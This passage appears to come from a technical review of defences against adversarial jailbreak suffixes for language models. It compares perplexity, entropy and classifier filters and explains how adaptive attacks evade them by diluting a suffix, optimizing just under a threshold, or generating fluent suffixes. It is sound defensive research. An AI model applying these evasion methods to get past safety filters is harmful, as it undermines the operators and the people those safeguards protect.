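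In the tests, both versions classified every prompt correctly with each of eight scoring models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama 2 (13 billion). They were less accurate at locating the suffix. For the smallest GPT-2, Hu and colleagues give two figures for the share of tokens labelled as suffix that really belonged to one, 89% in one place and 99% in another, with no obvious reason for the difference.

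The perfect scores are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. The test had 107 attacks, and its only examples without a suffix were 107 AdvBench requests. Zero false alarms in 107 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8%, even for prompts of that kind. None was code or a web address, which can also be long runs of improbable tokens. The rule about neighboring tokens helps prevent a false alarm over one strange word, but it would help less when the whole prompt is unusual.

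### Adding up small changes in entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested a detector on much harder prompts in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (ICML 2026). It uses entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token and doesn't depend on which token actually follows. They observed that entropy during an ordinary request resembles entropy during the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every user's message. Optimized suffixes often raise entropy and keep it raised. One intuition they give is that an attacker who wants readable text needs positions where many tokens would be plausible, and entropy is high at those positions.

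The detector has four steps:

1. It computes the entropy at each token of the system prompt and takes the median, along with a measure of spread based on the median distance from it.
2. For each token t of the user's message, it subtracts the median from the entropy and divides by the spread, which gives a standardized value Z_t.
3. It keeps a running total W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t − k), which starts at zero and can't go below it. The constant k was zero in the main tests.
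4. It raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold h.

This running total is a standard statistical method from 1954 called CUSUM. If h is 10, values that alternate between +2 and −2 never take the total above 2, because each fall cancels the rise before it. A steady value of +0.6 takes the total past 10 at the 17th token. The detector can therefore detect a mild but lasting shift, while a windowed perplexity filter works only if at least one stretch is very improbable. The last point where the total was zero also gives an estimate of where the suffix starts.

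The test used 1,012 attacks from five methods. Of these, 200 came from GCG and the rest from AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA, most of which try to produce readable text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues then selected 1,012 harmless prompts, half multilingual questions and half general instructions, to match the perplexity distribution of the more readable attacks. On these prompts, whole-prompt perplexity was no better than guessing at detecting attacks, as they intended.

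The table compares the entropy detector with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so random guessing gives 0.5. F1 is like F2 but weights missed attacks and false alarms equally. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67.

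| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Entropy detector, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Entropy detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The entropy detector was clearly better on both Llama models and the larger Qwen model. On the other models it was about the same or slightly better, except that its AUROC was lower on Vicuna-7B. It also located the suffix more precisely. On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks where the alarm came only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters.

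The improvement may come from the running total rather than from entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also applied the running total to each token's negative log-probability, the same quantity that a perplexity filter uses. On Llama-2-7B this gave an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. An operator who already has a perplexity filter might therefore gain most by replacing the windows with a running total.

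The false positive rates were high in a smaller test on Llama-2-7B with 724 attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with perplexities that matched those of the readable attacks or were two or three times as high, and left out Swahili and Finnish to avoid extreme effects from tokenization. With the threshold set for the best F1, the entropy detector caught 83% to 84% of the attacks and flagged 29%, 20% and 18% of the harmless prompts, in order of increasing perplexity. A windowed perplexity filter flagged 37%, 49% and 99% of the harmless prompts. At 99%, the filter no longer distinguished attacks from harmless prompts, and it got its best F1 by flagging nearly everything.

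Ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms, because these harmless prompts were deliberately difficult. But even a tenth of the lowest rate would produce about 18,000 false alarms in the million-prompt example.

The entropy detector also lost its advantage over windowed perplexity on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one attack method out while setting the threshold and then tested on that method, the average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49 for the entropy detector and 0.47 to 0.51 for windowed perplexity. These scores are low partly because each test had far more harmless prompts than attacks. Setting k below zero made the entropy detector more sensitive and restored a lead of 0.02 to 0.03, but this departs from the standard form of CUSUM.

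A high false positive rate matters less if an alarm only leads to another check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues placed the detector in front of Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, and passed on only the prompts that the detector flagged. Llama Guard took about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, the detector saved 42% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard and barely changed F1, from 0.81 to 0.82. The share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%, because attacks that the detector missed never reached the classifier. A windowed perplexity filter in the same role saved 18% of the calls.

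Attacks made up 4.2% of that stream. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose this share to reflect logs of real use, in which 3% to 10% of inputs are toxic or unsafe. That range covers all unsafe inputs, and optimized suffixes are presumably much rarer. The detector still sent 58% of all prompts to Llama Guard, so most of the prompts it sent were not attacks.

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, by Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, uses the entropy of the model's reply instead of the prompt. It weights the entropy of each output token by the token's relevance and compares the result with a threshold. The model has to begin its answer before this kind of detector can compute a score.

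### Training a classifier on known suffixes

Perplexity and entropy are indirect signs of a suffix. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) instead trains a classifier on examples of suffixes. One small model splits the prompt into roughly sentence-length pieces, and another, a version of the language model BERT, classifies each piece as part of a suffix or not. The system deletes the flagged pieces and passes the rest of the prompt to the protected model, whose safety training must handle the remaining request. An operator can choose a warning instead of deletion.

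Two rules reduce false alarms. If the classifier flags a piece but neither of its neighbors, the system keeps that piece, because an adversarial suffix rarely sits in the middle of harmless text. The system also keeps pieces that consist only of the word "question" or "answer".

Khachaturov and Mullins trained the classifier on harmless instructions combined with suffixes from a collection of 419,429. The suffixes came from GCG and from AmpleGCG, a language model that others had trained to produce similar suffixes. On held-out examples the classifier had an F1 of 98.4%. They then attacked three models with up to 20 suffixes per harmful request and counted an attack as successful if any suffix worked. The table gives the ASR in percent.

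| Model | Suffix generator | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AmpleGCG | 81.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AmpleGCG-Plus | 93.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | AmpleGCG | 92.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4 | AmpleGCG-Plus | 18.4 | 3.9 |

Khachaturov and Mullins claim in their abstract that the filter brings the attack success rate below 4%, but on GPT-3.5 the rate after filtering is 16.9%. GPT-3.5 complied with only 2.7% of the requests without a suffix, so most of the remaining successes were due to surviving suffix text. In one example, the filter deleted all but two ordinary words of the suffix, and those were enough to make the model comply. Khachaturov and Mullins attribute such cases to the model's weak safety training.

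The low rates on the other models also have limited scope, because the test suffixes came from the same family of generators as the training suffixes. A perplexity filter needs no examples of attacks, but this classifier is trained on them and may not recognize suffixes from a method absent from its training data.

When the classifier wrongly flags part of a harmless prompt, the system deletes that part without telling the user. Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge that unusual phrasing could trigger this and that they tuned the system to favor security. In the attack tests, the system deleted the entire prompt in 2.9% of cases, because it either classified the request as a suffix or failed to separate the two.

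Khachaturov and Mullins estimated how the filter affects ordinary use by running standard benchmarks with and without it. Scores on arithmetic problems and on questions about common misconceptions changed by at most 1.5%. Scores fell more on two tests of common sense, by 3.0% to 3.4% on HellaSwag and 3.9% to 5.1% on WinoGrande. They consider the overall effect minimal, but both tests rely on incomplete sentences, and the classifier may have misclassified some of these fragments as suffixes.

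## Perplexity filters against attackers who optimize for them

Perplexity filters catch nearly all plain GCG suffixes, but plain GCG is not designed to evade them. An attacker who expects a filter can search for a suffix that makes the model comply and also keeps perplexity below the threshold, or can keep the same suffix and change the text around it. Researchers tried both approaches between 2023 and 2025, with very different results.

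### Adding perplexity to the loss

Jain and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2023. They gave GCG a loss with two terms:

loss = (1 − α) × L_target + α × L_ppl

L_target is the original loss, which falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its response by agreeing. L_ppl falls as the text becomes more probable. The weight α balances the two, so the search is ordinary GCG at α = 0 and optimizes only for probable text at α = 1. Jain and colleagues tried six weights within the original attack's computing budget and measured the ASR on 100 AdvBench requests.

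Lowering one term usually raises the other. The tokens that most increase the chance of an agreeable opening tend to be odd ones, while tokens that fit the sentence tend to have little effect on the model's reply. If replacing one token would lower L_target by 0.5 and raise L_ppl by 3, then with a weight of 0.1 the loss changes by −0.45 + 0.30 = −0.15, so the replacement is an improvement. With a weight of 0.2, the loss changes by −0.40 + 0.60 = +0.20, so the replacement is no longer an improvement.

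An attacker working on images rarely faces this problem. An image has thousands of pixel values, each of which can change by a tiny amount, so some combination of changes will usually serve both goals. A 20-token suffix has only 20 positions, and each can change only by swapping one whole token for another. Jain and colleagues expected an image optimizer to minimize a combined loss like this one quickly, and they found the contrast with text striking.

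With a weight of 0.1, almost all the attacked prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The ASR had also fallen toward the unattacked rate. At higher weights the ASR soon dropped below that rate, so an attacker would do better to send the request without a suffix, since the thresholds let every plain AdvBench request through.

Jain and colleagues then kept the weight at 0.1 and varied the suffix length. The ASR in the table is measured before any filtering, and both columns are percentages.

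| Suffix length | ASR | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32 | 17 |
| 10 tokens | 52 | 32 |
| 5 tokens | 34 | 27 |

The 10-token suffix was better on both measures. One reason may be that a fixed search budget covers a smaller space more thoroughly. Jain and colleagues note that extra tokens enlarge the space without guaranteeing a better result. Five tokens may be too few to change the model's reply reliably.

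To succeed against the filtered model, a prompt has to both pass the filter and work. If the two were independent, 52% and 32% would give a combined rate of about 17% for the 10-token suffix, compared with 9% for 5 tokens and 5% for 20. The real rates could well be lower, because the most effective suffixes probably also have the highest perplexity. The suffixes were optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco, whose unattacked rates were 5% and 31%, an average of 18%. If the figures in the table are averages over those two models, then even the best suffix did not raise the attacker's success rate.

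Jain and colleagues concluded that the defense succeeds even against a white-box attacker, if the attacker has only the optimizers of the time. They wrote that text optimizers might or might not improve rapidly, and they named better optimizers as the most important open question. Within a year, *FLRT* (2024) reported that an optimizer with a similar penalty could find attack text that the target model rated as highly probable, although it looked like nonsense to people.

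### The Purple Problem

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested perplexity filtering on a harmless artificial task. An output counts as unsafe if it contains the word "purple", capitalized or not, and as safe otherwise.

They chose this rule because a defense can fail either by defining harm in a way that permits something it should have stopped, or by not enforcing a sound definition. An ordinary ASR mixes these failures together and adds the judge's errors. When "unsafe" means containing a particular word, the definition is correct by construction and a program can check it without error, so any failure is a failure of enforcement.

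Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word, on topics from fairy tales to sports. They used three models of about 7 billion parameters: an instruction-tuned Llama, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. The models initially used the word in 85% to 89% of their answers to the test questions. After training on pairs of answers with and without it, all three avoided it every time. When GCG suffixes were added, the trained models avoided the word in at most 3.5% of cases.

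Next they put a perplexity filter in front of the trained models and set its threshold to the highest perplexity of any test question. The combination worked perfectly against the plain suffixes on all three models.

In their adaptive attack, Kim and colleagues kept the gibberish suffix but diluted it with highly predictable text, which lowered the prompt's overall perplexity. The defended models then avoided the word on 0.0% of the questions for Llama, 6.7% for Vicuna and 24.2% for Llama-2-Chat. Jain and colleagues had instead optimized the suffix itself to be more probable, which removed most of its effect. Dilution avoids this tradeoff because it leaves the suffix unchanged. The added text may still have weakened the suffix somewhat, which could explain why Llama-2-Chat avoided the word on about a quarter of the questions.

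Almost all of the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than every natural prompt, so a filter with a maximum perplexity would have to block every natural prompt to block them. Kim and colleagues also claim that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack, but their data don't quite support that. The adapted prompts were much longer than one-sentence questions and had unusually low perplexities, so a classifier trained on both measures could probably have told the two groups apart. The claim is more plausible for a real service, where many harmless prompts are also long and predictable.

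A more serious limit is that Kim and colleagues tested only whole-prompt perplexity. The gibberish was still in the prompts, and a window entirely inside it would still have had high perplexity. Their result shows that the whole-prompt filter fails against attackers who know about it, but it doesn't change what Jain and colleagues found about the windowed filter.

The task may also be easier for the attacker than a real jailbreak, because the model only has to produce one word anywhere in its reply, whereas for a harmful answer it has to keep complying for several paragraphs. But the models had been trained specifically against this word, which may have made the task harder, and successful attacks on them needed longer suffixes than attacks on the models without this training.

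Kim and colleagues think this problem applies generally to defenses that look only at the input. The rule restricts what the model writes, while perplexity is a heuristic about what the user writes, so they expect attackers always to find prompts that pass the filter and still make the model break the rule. Checking the output for the forbidden word would enforce the rule perfectly in this case, but an output check for real harms can only be as good as its definition of harm.

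Attackers who target retrieval systems, which fetch documents for a model to read, can also achieve low perplexity. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 100 documents containing hidden instructions and 100 clean ones. The malicious documents had higher perplexity at first, but a simple change to them lowered it to 14.4, below the average of the clean documents.

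### A filter made from counts of token pairs

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, returned to filters based on short stretches of text. They wanted to compare different attacks under the same constraint, but objected to using perplexity from a large language model because its values differ between models and are hard to explain, and computing them for every candidate takes a lot of computation. They also objected that the scoring model is itself a neural network, which an attacker can fool like any other.

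Their filter uses a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. The probability of token b after token a is

P(b | a) = C(a b) / C(a)

where C counts how often the pair, or the single token, occurs in a large body of text. The filter adds one to the count of every pair, so that a pair it has never seen gets a very small probability instead of zero. Boreiko and colleagues took the counts from 1 trillion tokens of Dolma, an open collection that includes web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. Scoring a prompt requires only looking up numbers in a table, with no graphics processor.

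The filter slides a window of 8 tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven adjacent pairs, and its perplexity is

PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

If any window scores above 38,276, the filter blocks the prompt.

Because this is a geometric mean, a single strange pair can't trigger the filter. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a pair that never occurs in Dolma has a probability of 1 in 30 million. A window with two unseen pairs and five ordinary ones scores about 19,000, which is below the threshold. With three unseen pairs it scores about 83,000, and the filter blocks the prompt. An attacker can therefore still use unseen pairs but has to spread them out.

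Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of real text would pass. On 27,630 prompts from a cleaned version of the Alpaca instruction set, the filter had a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 8.9% for the windowed filter of 2023 on the AlpacaEval instructions. They also tried contexts longer than pairs, up to six tokens, but these separated attacks from ordinary text less well, since most long combinations of tokens never occur even in a huge collection. Among window lengths of 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, 8 worked best, and no GCG suffix in their calibration set of 95 passed at that length.

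The false positive rate is much higher in some other languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 harmful requests, the filter blocked 69% of the Finnish ones, 60% of the Hungarian, 52% of the Polish and 38% of the French, compared with 0.3% of the English originals. A service with many Finnish users couldn't use this threshold. The filter blocked only 0.3% of the Japanese requests and none of the Korean or Chinese ones. The tokenizer may explain the difference. It was designed mainly for English and probably breaks Korean and Chinese characters into small units that often occur together, while it cuts Finnish words into fragments that rarely appear next to each other in English text.

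### Five attacks on ten models

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks against ten open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, most of them from the Llama and Gemma families. They used 300 requests from HarmBench and gave every model the safety instructions written for Llama 2. Two attacks, GCG and a random search, optimize strings without regard to readability. The random search appears to be the attack that Mura and colleagues call SAA, which places a fixed template around an optimized suffix. The other three, AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR, are designed to produce readable text.

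Each attack ran in its original form and in an adapted version that used only text the filter would accept. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, static attack | Filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28 | 0.9 | 24 |
| Random search | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The ten models' rates for static GCG with the filter average 0.9%. The paper gives the average as 9%, which is the sum of the rates.

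The filter nearly eliminated the two strongest attacks, both of which produce gibberish, until they were adapted to evade it. The adapted versions recovered most of their success and still did better than the three attacks that aim for readable text. Boreiko and colleagues consider this their main finding about attacks. An attacker facing this filter would do better to adapt a gibberish attack than to switch to a readable one, although researchers had often dismissed gibberish as impractical because a filter would catch it.

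The adapted suffixes were still jumbles of words. For random search on Llama-2-7B, the median bigram perplexity of the worst window fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. Llama-2-7B's own perplexity for the same kind of window fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, which is still extremely high. The search had avoided pairs that never occur in Dolma and used more common ones, so no window contained enough rare pairs to exceed the limit.

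The filter helped much more on some models than on others. For adapted random search, the ASR fell from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, from 95% to 80% on Llama-3-8B and from 95% to 81% on Llama-3.2-1B. It fell by 5 points or less on each of the other seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it went from 97% to 96%. The bigram counts suggest one reason for the difference between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Even without adaptation, random search used more common pairs on Llama-3.1-8B than on Llama-2-7B, so the filter constrained it less. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the newer model on adversarial prompts, which would have made it more resistant to gibberish.

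Some of the successes, especially on weakly trained models such as Vicuna-13B, are probably requests that the model would have answered without an attack, and the tables include no unattacked rate for comparison. This matters much less for random search, at 82%, than for GCG, at 24%. Random search also relies on a template, so its high ASR doesn't measure the effect of the suffix alone. The judge probably made all the rates slightly too low. On 2,000 responses that two of the researchers labelled by hand, it missed 18% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

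The column for static attacks is the best argument for keeping such a filter, because many attackers copy published suffixes and may never adapt them to a particular service. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) found something similar with a whole-prompt filter followed by a classifier that checks the model's output. Averaged over 13 models, unadapted GCG succeeded at most 1.0% of the time against this combination. Lower-perplexity suffixes chosen from more natural text still succeeded about 17% of the time. A perplexity filter may do nothing against jailbreaks written in fluent prose. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), one flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds.

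### Stricter thresholds

A threshold that passes 99.9% of real text is lenient, and a stricter one leaves the attacker fewer token pairs to use. Boreiko and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the first 50 of their requests. Adapted random search succeeded on 62% of them under the standard threshold, but on at most about 25% when they tightened the threshold to pass only 95% of real text.

At that setting the filter would wrongly flag about 50,000 in a million harmless prompts instead of about 1,000. This false positive rate of about 5% is close to the 2023 whole-prompt filter's 6.3%, a rate Jain and colleagues thought too high.

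The benefit may also be specific to Llama-2-7B. Boreiko and colleagues optimized prompts on that model at each perplexity threshold, then sent them to three GPT models from OpenAI and three larger open models. On most of these, the ASR stayed high whichever threshold the prompts were optimized for. The transfer was weakest on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which they attribute to its extensive safety training. If prompts that satisfy a strict limit work about as well on GPT-4o as prompts that satisfy a loose one, a stricter filter in front of GPT-4o would mostly add false alarms. The overall result therefore seems to count against their view that providers could improve safety considerably by controlling perplexity, with little effect on users.

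### Why the tests of 2023 and 2025 disagree

Boreiko and colleagues criticize the 2023 test by Jain and colleagues for creating a false sense of security. Jain and colleagues used models with little safety training, including Vicuna-7B, yet reported low success for their adapted attack. Low success on such easy targets probably means the attack was weak. In the later test, adapted GCG succeeded on 60% of requests to Vicuna-13B.

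Optimizers had improved, as Jain and colleagues thought they might, and this explains part of the gap, since random search did far better than GCG on every model. But GCG itself lost only 4 points on average in 2025, with the same basic algorithm that had failed in 2023, so other differences between the tests must have mattered too.

One difference between the attacks is how they treated perplexity. A weighted loss keeps lowering perplexity even when the prompt would already pass the filter, and each further reduction makes the suffix less effective. The adapted attacks of 2025 treated the threshold as a limit. Reducing perplexity further below it had no benefit, so the search could focus on making the model comply. The suffixes stayed close to the limit, with a median perplexity of 36,045 against a threshold of 38,276.

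The windowed filter of 2023 was also stricter. It flagged about 9% of harmless instructions, compared with 0.1% for the bigram filter, so the later attackers had far more room to evade detection. Jain and colleagues also looked for suffixes that worked on two models at once, which is harder than optimizing GCG separately for each request, as Boreiko and colleagues did.

The 2023 finding that a suffix can't be both effective and probable enough to pass therefore doesn't hold for a lenient filter. It is less clear whether it holds for a strict windowed filter. The drop to 25% on Llama-2-7B suggests that a strict filter still makes attacks considerably less successful on at least one model, although a 25% success rate is well short of a complete defense.

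### Scoring with the target model

The 2025 test is open to the objection that a bigram model is crude. It scores only pairs of neighbors, so a meaningless sentence can get a low perplexity if each pair is common. Llama-2-7B gave the adapted suffixes a perplexity of 56,000, which indicates that they were much less plausible under a large model.

Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted random search to a filter that used Llama-2-7B to score the prompts sent to that same model. They again chose thresholds that let 99.9% of harmless text pass, 5,000 for windows and 15,900 for the whole query. Most of the suffixes that had passed the bigram filter would have failed the windowed version, so the attack had to search for new ones. The table gives the results on 50 requests. Computation is the median number of arithmetic operations the attack needed, relative to the attack with no filter.

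| Filter | ASR (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1.0 |
| Bigram, 8-token window | 62 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, windowed | 62 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, whole query | 62 | 6.8 |

For the last row, Boreiko and colleagues reused the windowed filter's results instead of running a separate attack, because every prompt written for that filter also passed the whole-query filter.

Both filters had a measured ASR of 62%, but with 50 requests the true rate for each could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%, so one filter could be noticeably better than the other even though they scored the same. The attack on the model-scored filter was also limited to far fewer search steps to save computation, and a longer search might have succeeded more often.

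Checking a candidate against Llama-2-7B clearly takes the attacker more computation than checking it against the bigram filter, because the attacker has to run the model instead of looking up a few numbers. Boreiko and colleagues don't count this as an advantage. They compare it to security by obscurity, because the jailbreaks still exist, and researchers with limited resources will fail to find them and then overrate the defense. Jain and colleagues would count it as an advantage, since they value a defense that greatly increases the computation an attack requires.

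Estimated attack times support Boreiko and colleagues. On hardware that performs 10^14 operations per second, the median attack would take about 6 minutes with no filter, 9 minutes with the bigram filter and 39 minutes with the model-scored filter. The extra half hour that the model-scored filter adds to each request would hinder someone who wants thousands of harmful answers, but it wouldn't hinder someone who needs only one.

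## Suffixes that read as ordinary text

The suffixes that Boreiko and colleagues adapted were still jumbles of words, just probable enough to pass the filter. A suffix that reads as ordinary text can pass easily. If a harmful prompt and a harmless one both have a perplexity of 40, no threshold can block only the harmful one. The classifier that Alon and Kamfonas trained on perplexity and length missed every human-written jailbreak in its test set for much the same reason.

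Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, write the attacker's task as a search for a suffix e that solves

maximize p(harmful answer | x + e), subject to p_nat(x + e) ≥ γ

where x is the harmful request, p_nat is the probability of the text under natural language, and γ is the lowest probability that will do. A perplexity filter in effect sets γ, and the operator can't raise it so far that ordinary prompts fail, so ordinary text always remains available to the attacker. Whether some ordinary text makes the model comply depends on the model's safety training, which the filter doesn't change.

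Generated attacks can overlap almost completely with harmless text in perplexity. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) generated attack prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in text anywhere in a passage rather than only continue it. Under the target model, these prompts had perplexities similar to those of harmless conversations, human-written prompts, and the plain harmful requests. The paper concludes that simple likelihood-based defenses are unlikely to detect them. This conclusion follows for filters that score whole prompts, but a filter that scores smaller windows of text might still find a high-perplexity passage in some of them.

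### Where the fluency comes from

Readable attacks get their fluency from four sources:

- Some add a fluency term to the objective, which rewards text that a language model finds probable. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN and COLD-Attack do this.
- Others sample from a language model, so that each token is a likely continuation of the text before it. BEAST is an example.
- AdvPrompter and GASP train a language model to write suffixes, and it can then produce one for a new request without a fresh search.
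- Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and rewrites them.

The two AutoDANs are different attacks that both appeared in 2023. Basani and Zhang compared GASP with the one by Liu and colleagues.

An open language model rated the readability of 100 prompts from each attack, scoring them between 0 and 1 for coherence, fluency, clarity and conciseness. GASP scored 0.94, about the same as PAIR and TAP, two attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. GCG and Liu's AutoDAN scored much lower.

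In a survey, 52 people, mostly university students, rated 20 prompts without knowing which of four attacks had produced them. Basani and Zhang report that 79.23% of participants found GASP's prompts the easiest to read and 16.15% chose AdvPrompter's. These percentages don't match whole numbers of people out of 52, but they do match 206 and 42 out of 260, so each participant probably made five choices. Participants more often flagged the prompts from GCG and Liu's AutoDAN as adversarial, so starting from human writing, as AutoDAN does, doesn't guarantee a natural result.

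Readable suffixes weren't more effective than gibberish on the first try. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on AdvBench requests. Basani and Zhang ran GCG and Liu's AutoDAN only once per request because repeated runs took too much compute.

| Attack | Tries | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 | 66 | 46 |
| Liu's AutoDAN | 1 | 69 | 35 |
| AdvPrompter | 1 | 68 | 21 |
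| GASP | 1 | 56 | 24 |
| AdvPrompter | 10 | 95 | 51 |
| GASP | 10 | 97 | 63 |

On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded about twice as often as either trained generator did with one try. The generators overtook GCG only when given ten tries, but the extra tries took little time because a trained model writes suffixes quickly. Boreiko and colleagues also found that readable attacks were weak, with average success rates of 10% to 22% before any filtering.

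These numbers are uncertain because Basani and Zhang scored the responses with GASPEval, a judge they had built to guide GASP's search, so it may favor GASP. On a different set of 100 requests, GASP's success rate with ten tries on Llama-2-7B was 64% by GASPEval, 31% by StrongREJECT (a judge that others developed), and 0% by string matching.

### What a filter and an output classifier each stop

*Logit-Gap Steering* found readable suffixes that were at least as effective as GCG's. Its search considers only tokens that the target model already finds fairly likely, so it belongs with the attacks that sample from a language model. It aims to close a gap at the first token of the reply:

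gap = (highest logit of any refusing token) − (highest logit of any agreeing token)

A model converts scores called logits into probabilities, and a token whose logit is higher than another's by d is e^d times as probable. On plain harmful requests, the median gap between the logits of Llama-3.2-1B's most likely refusing token and its most likely agreeing token was 12.7, which makes the refusing token about 330,000 times as probable. A suffix closes the gap when it makes the agreeing token at least as probable as the refusing one.

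The logit-gap suffixes had a median perplexity of 23 when scored without the request, compared with 29,885 for GCG suffixes. These medians match those of the five logit-gap and three GCG suffixes listed in the paper, so the sample is very small. The search also produced three less fluent variants, with representative perplexities of 720 and 3,086. Both are well below 18,204, the lowest value listed for GCG, so a larger sample would probably still show lower perplexity for logit-gap suffixes.

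The main test ran all 520 requests in the AdvBench file on 13 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each method had eight suffixes per model family, and an attack counted as successful if any of the eight worked. The perplexity filter scored the whole prompt and blocked it if its perplexity was above 1,000. In a separate test, Llama Guard 3 classified the model's response instead. The table gives the average ASR in percent.

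| Suffix type | No defense | Perplexity filter | Classifier on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4 | 52.7 | 6.1 |
| GCG | 64.7 | 1.0 | 8.5 |
| Logit-gap | 76.9 | 76.0 | 17.5 |

Passing the perplexity filter is weak evidence that a suffix reads as ordinary text. The filter nearly eliminated GCG and barely affected the logit-gap suffixes, but it also barely affected random characters, which aren't readable. The random suffix that the paper lists had a perplexity of 871, which is below the threshold even without the request's text to lower it. Random characters may score lower than GCG suffixes because a model can predict more of them after several have appeared, and because there are only about a hundred common characters, while GCG chooses from tens of thousands of tokens.

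Alon and Kamfonas chose the threshold of 1,000 for GPT-2, but the filter in the table used Llama-3.2-1B. When GPT-2 did the scoring, GCG still succeeded 13.9% of the time and the logit-gap suffixes 76.4%. Switching the scoring model changed the success rate of GCG's gibberish suffixes but barely affected that of the logit-gap suffixes.

With one suffix and no defense, each of the three methods succeeded on about 31% of requests on average. Restricting the search to likely tokens therefore didn't make a single suffix noticeably weaker or stronger in this test. Trying eight suffixes helped the logit-gap method more than GCG because the logit-gap suffixes tended to fail on different requests, while the GCG suffixes often failed on the same ones.

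The classifier on the response cut the three success rates by 48, 56 and 59 percentage points, in the order of the table. *Logit-Gap Steering* attributes the similar cuts to the classifier's reliance on the content of the answer, whatever suffix produced it. But the share of successes that survived was less even, at about 11% with random characters, 13% with GCG and 23% with logit-gap suffixes. The greater variety of the logit-gap suffixes may explain this too, since when several of them work on the same request, the attacker has several chances to get an answer past the classifier.

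Safety training can also help where a perplexity filter can't. In a small experiment, the researchers trained two models to refuse requests with four of the suffixes and tested them on four others. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the unseen suffixes succeeded only 1.5% of the time, and a new search found no suffix that worked. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the unseen suffixes succeeded 63.8% of the time, and a new search reached a 56.2% success rate. The researchers tried only one training configuration, so the difference may not be due to size alone.

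Success rates also varied widely between undefended models. The eight logit-gap suffixes succeeded on 37.9% of requests to Qwen2.5-72B and 91.5% of those to Qwen3-32B, a newer model from the same developer. Suffixes sent to Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, succeeded 5.4% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 4.0% for a simple baseline. A suffix that passes every perplexity filter can still fail because the model refuses the request.

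### Fluent suffixes that break when the text changes

Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM rely on the suffix being fragile, and a fluent suffix could be as fragile as a gibberish one. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B with five attacks and three defenses in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, which they have since revised.

The paper's perplexity filter scored windows of only three tokens and set its threshold at the 99th percentile for harmless text. The paraphrasing defense used GPT-4o-mini to restate each prompt. SmoothLLM made six copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters changed. I-GCG and AdvPrefix refine GCG, and DJA is the attack that the paper introduces. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on AdvBench requests.

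| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | Paraphrasing | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| I-GCG | 15 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| AdvPrefix | 25 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| COLD-Attack | 35 | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| DJA | 100 | 87 | 98 | 99 |

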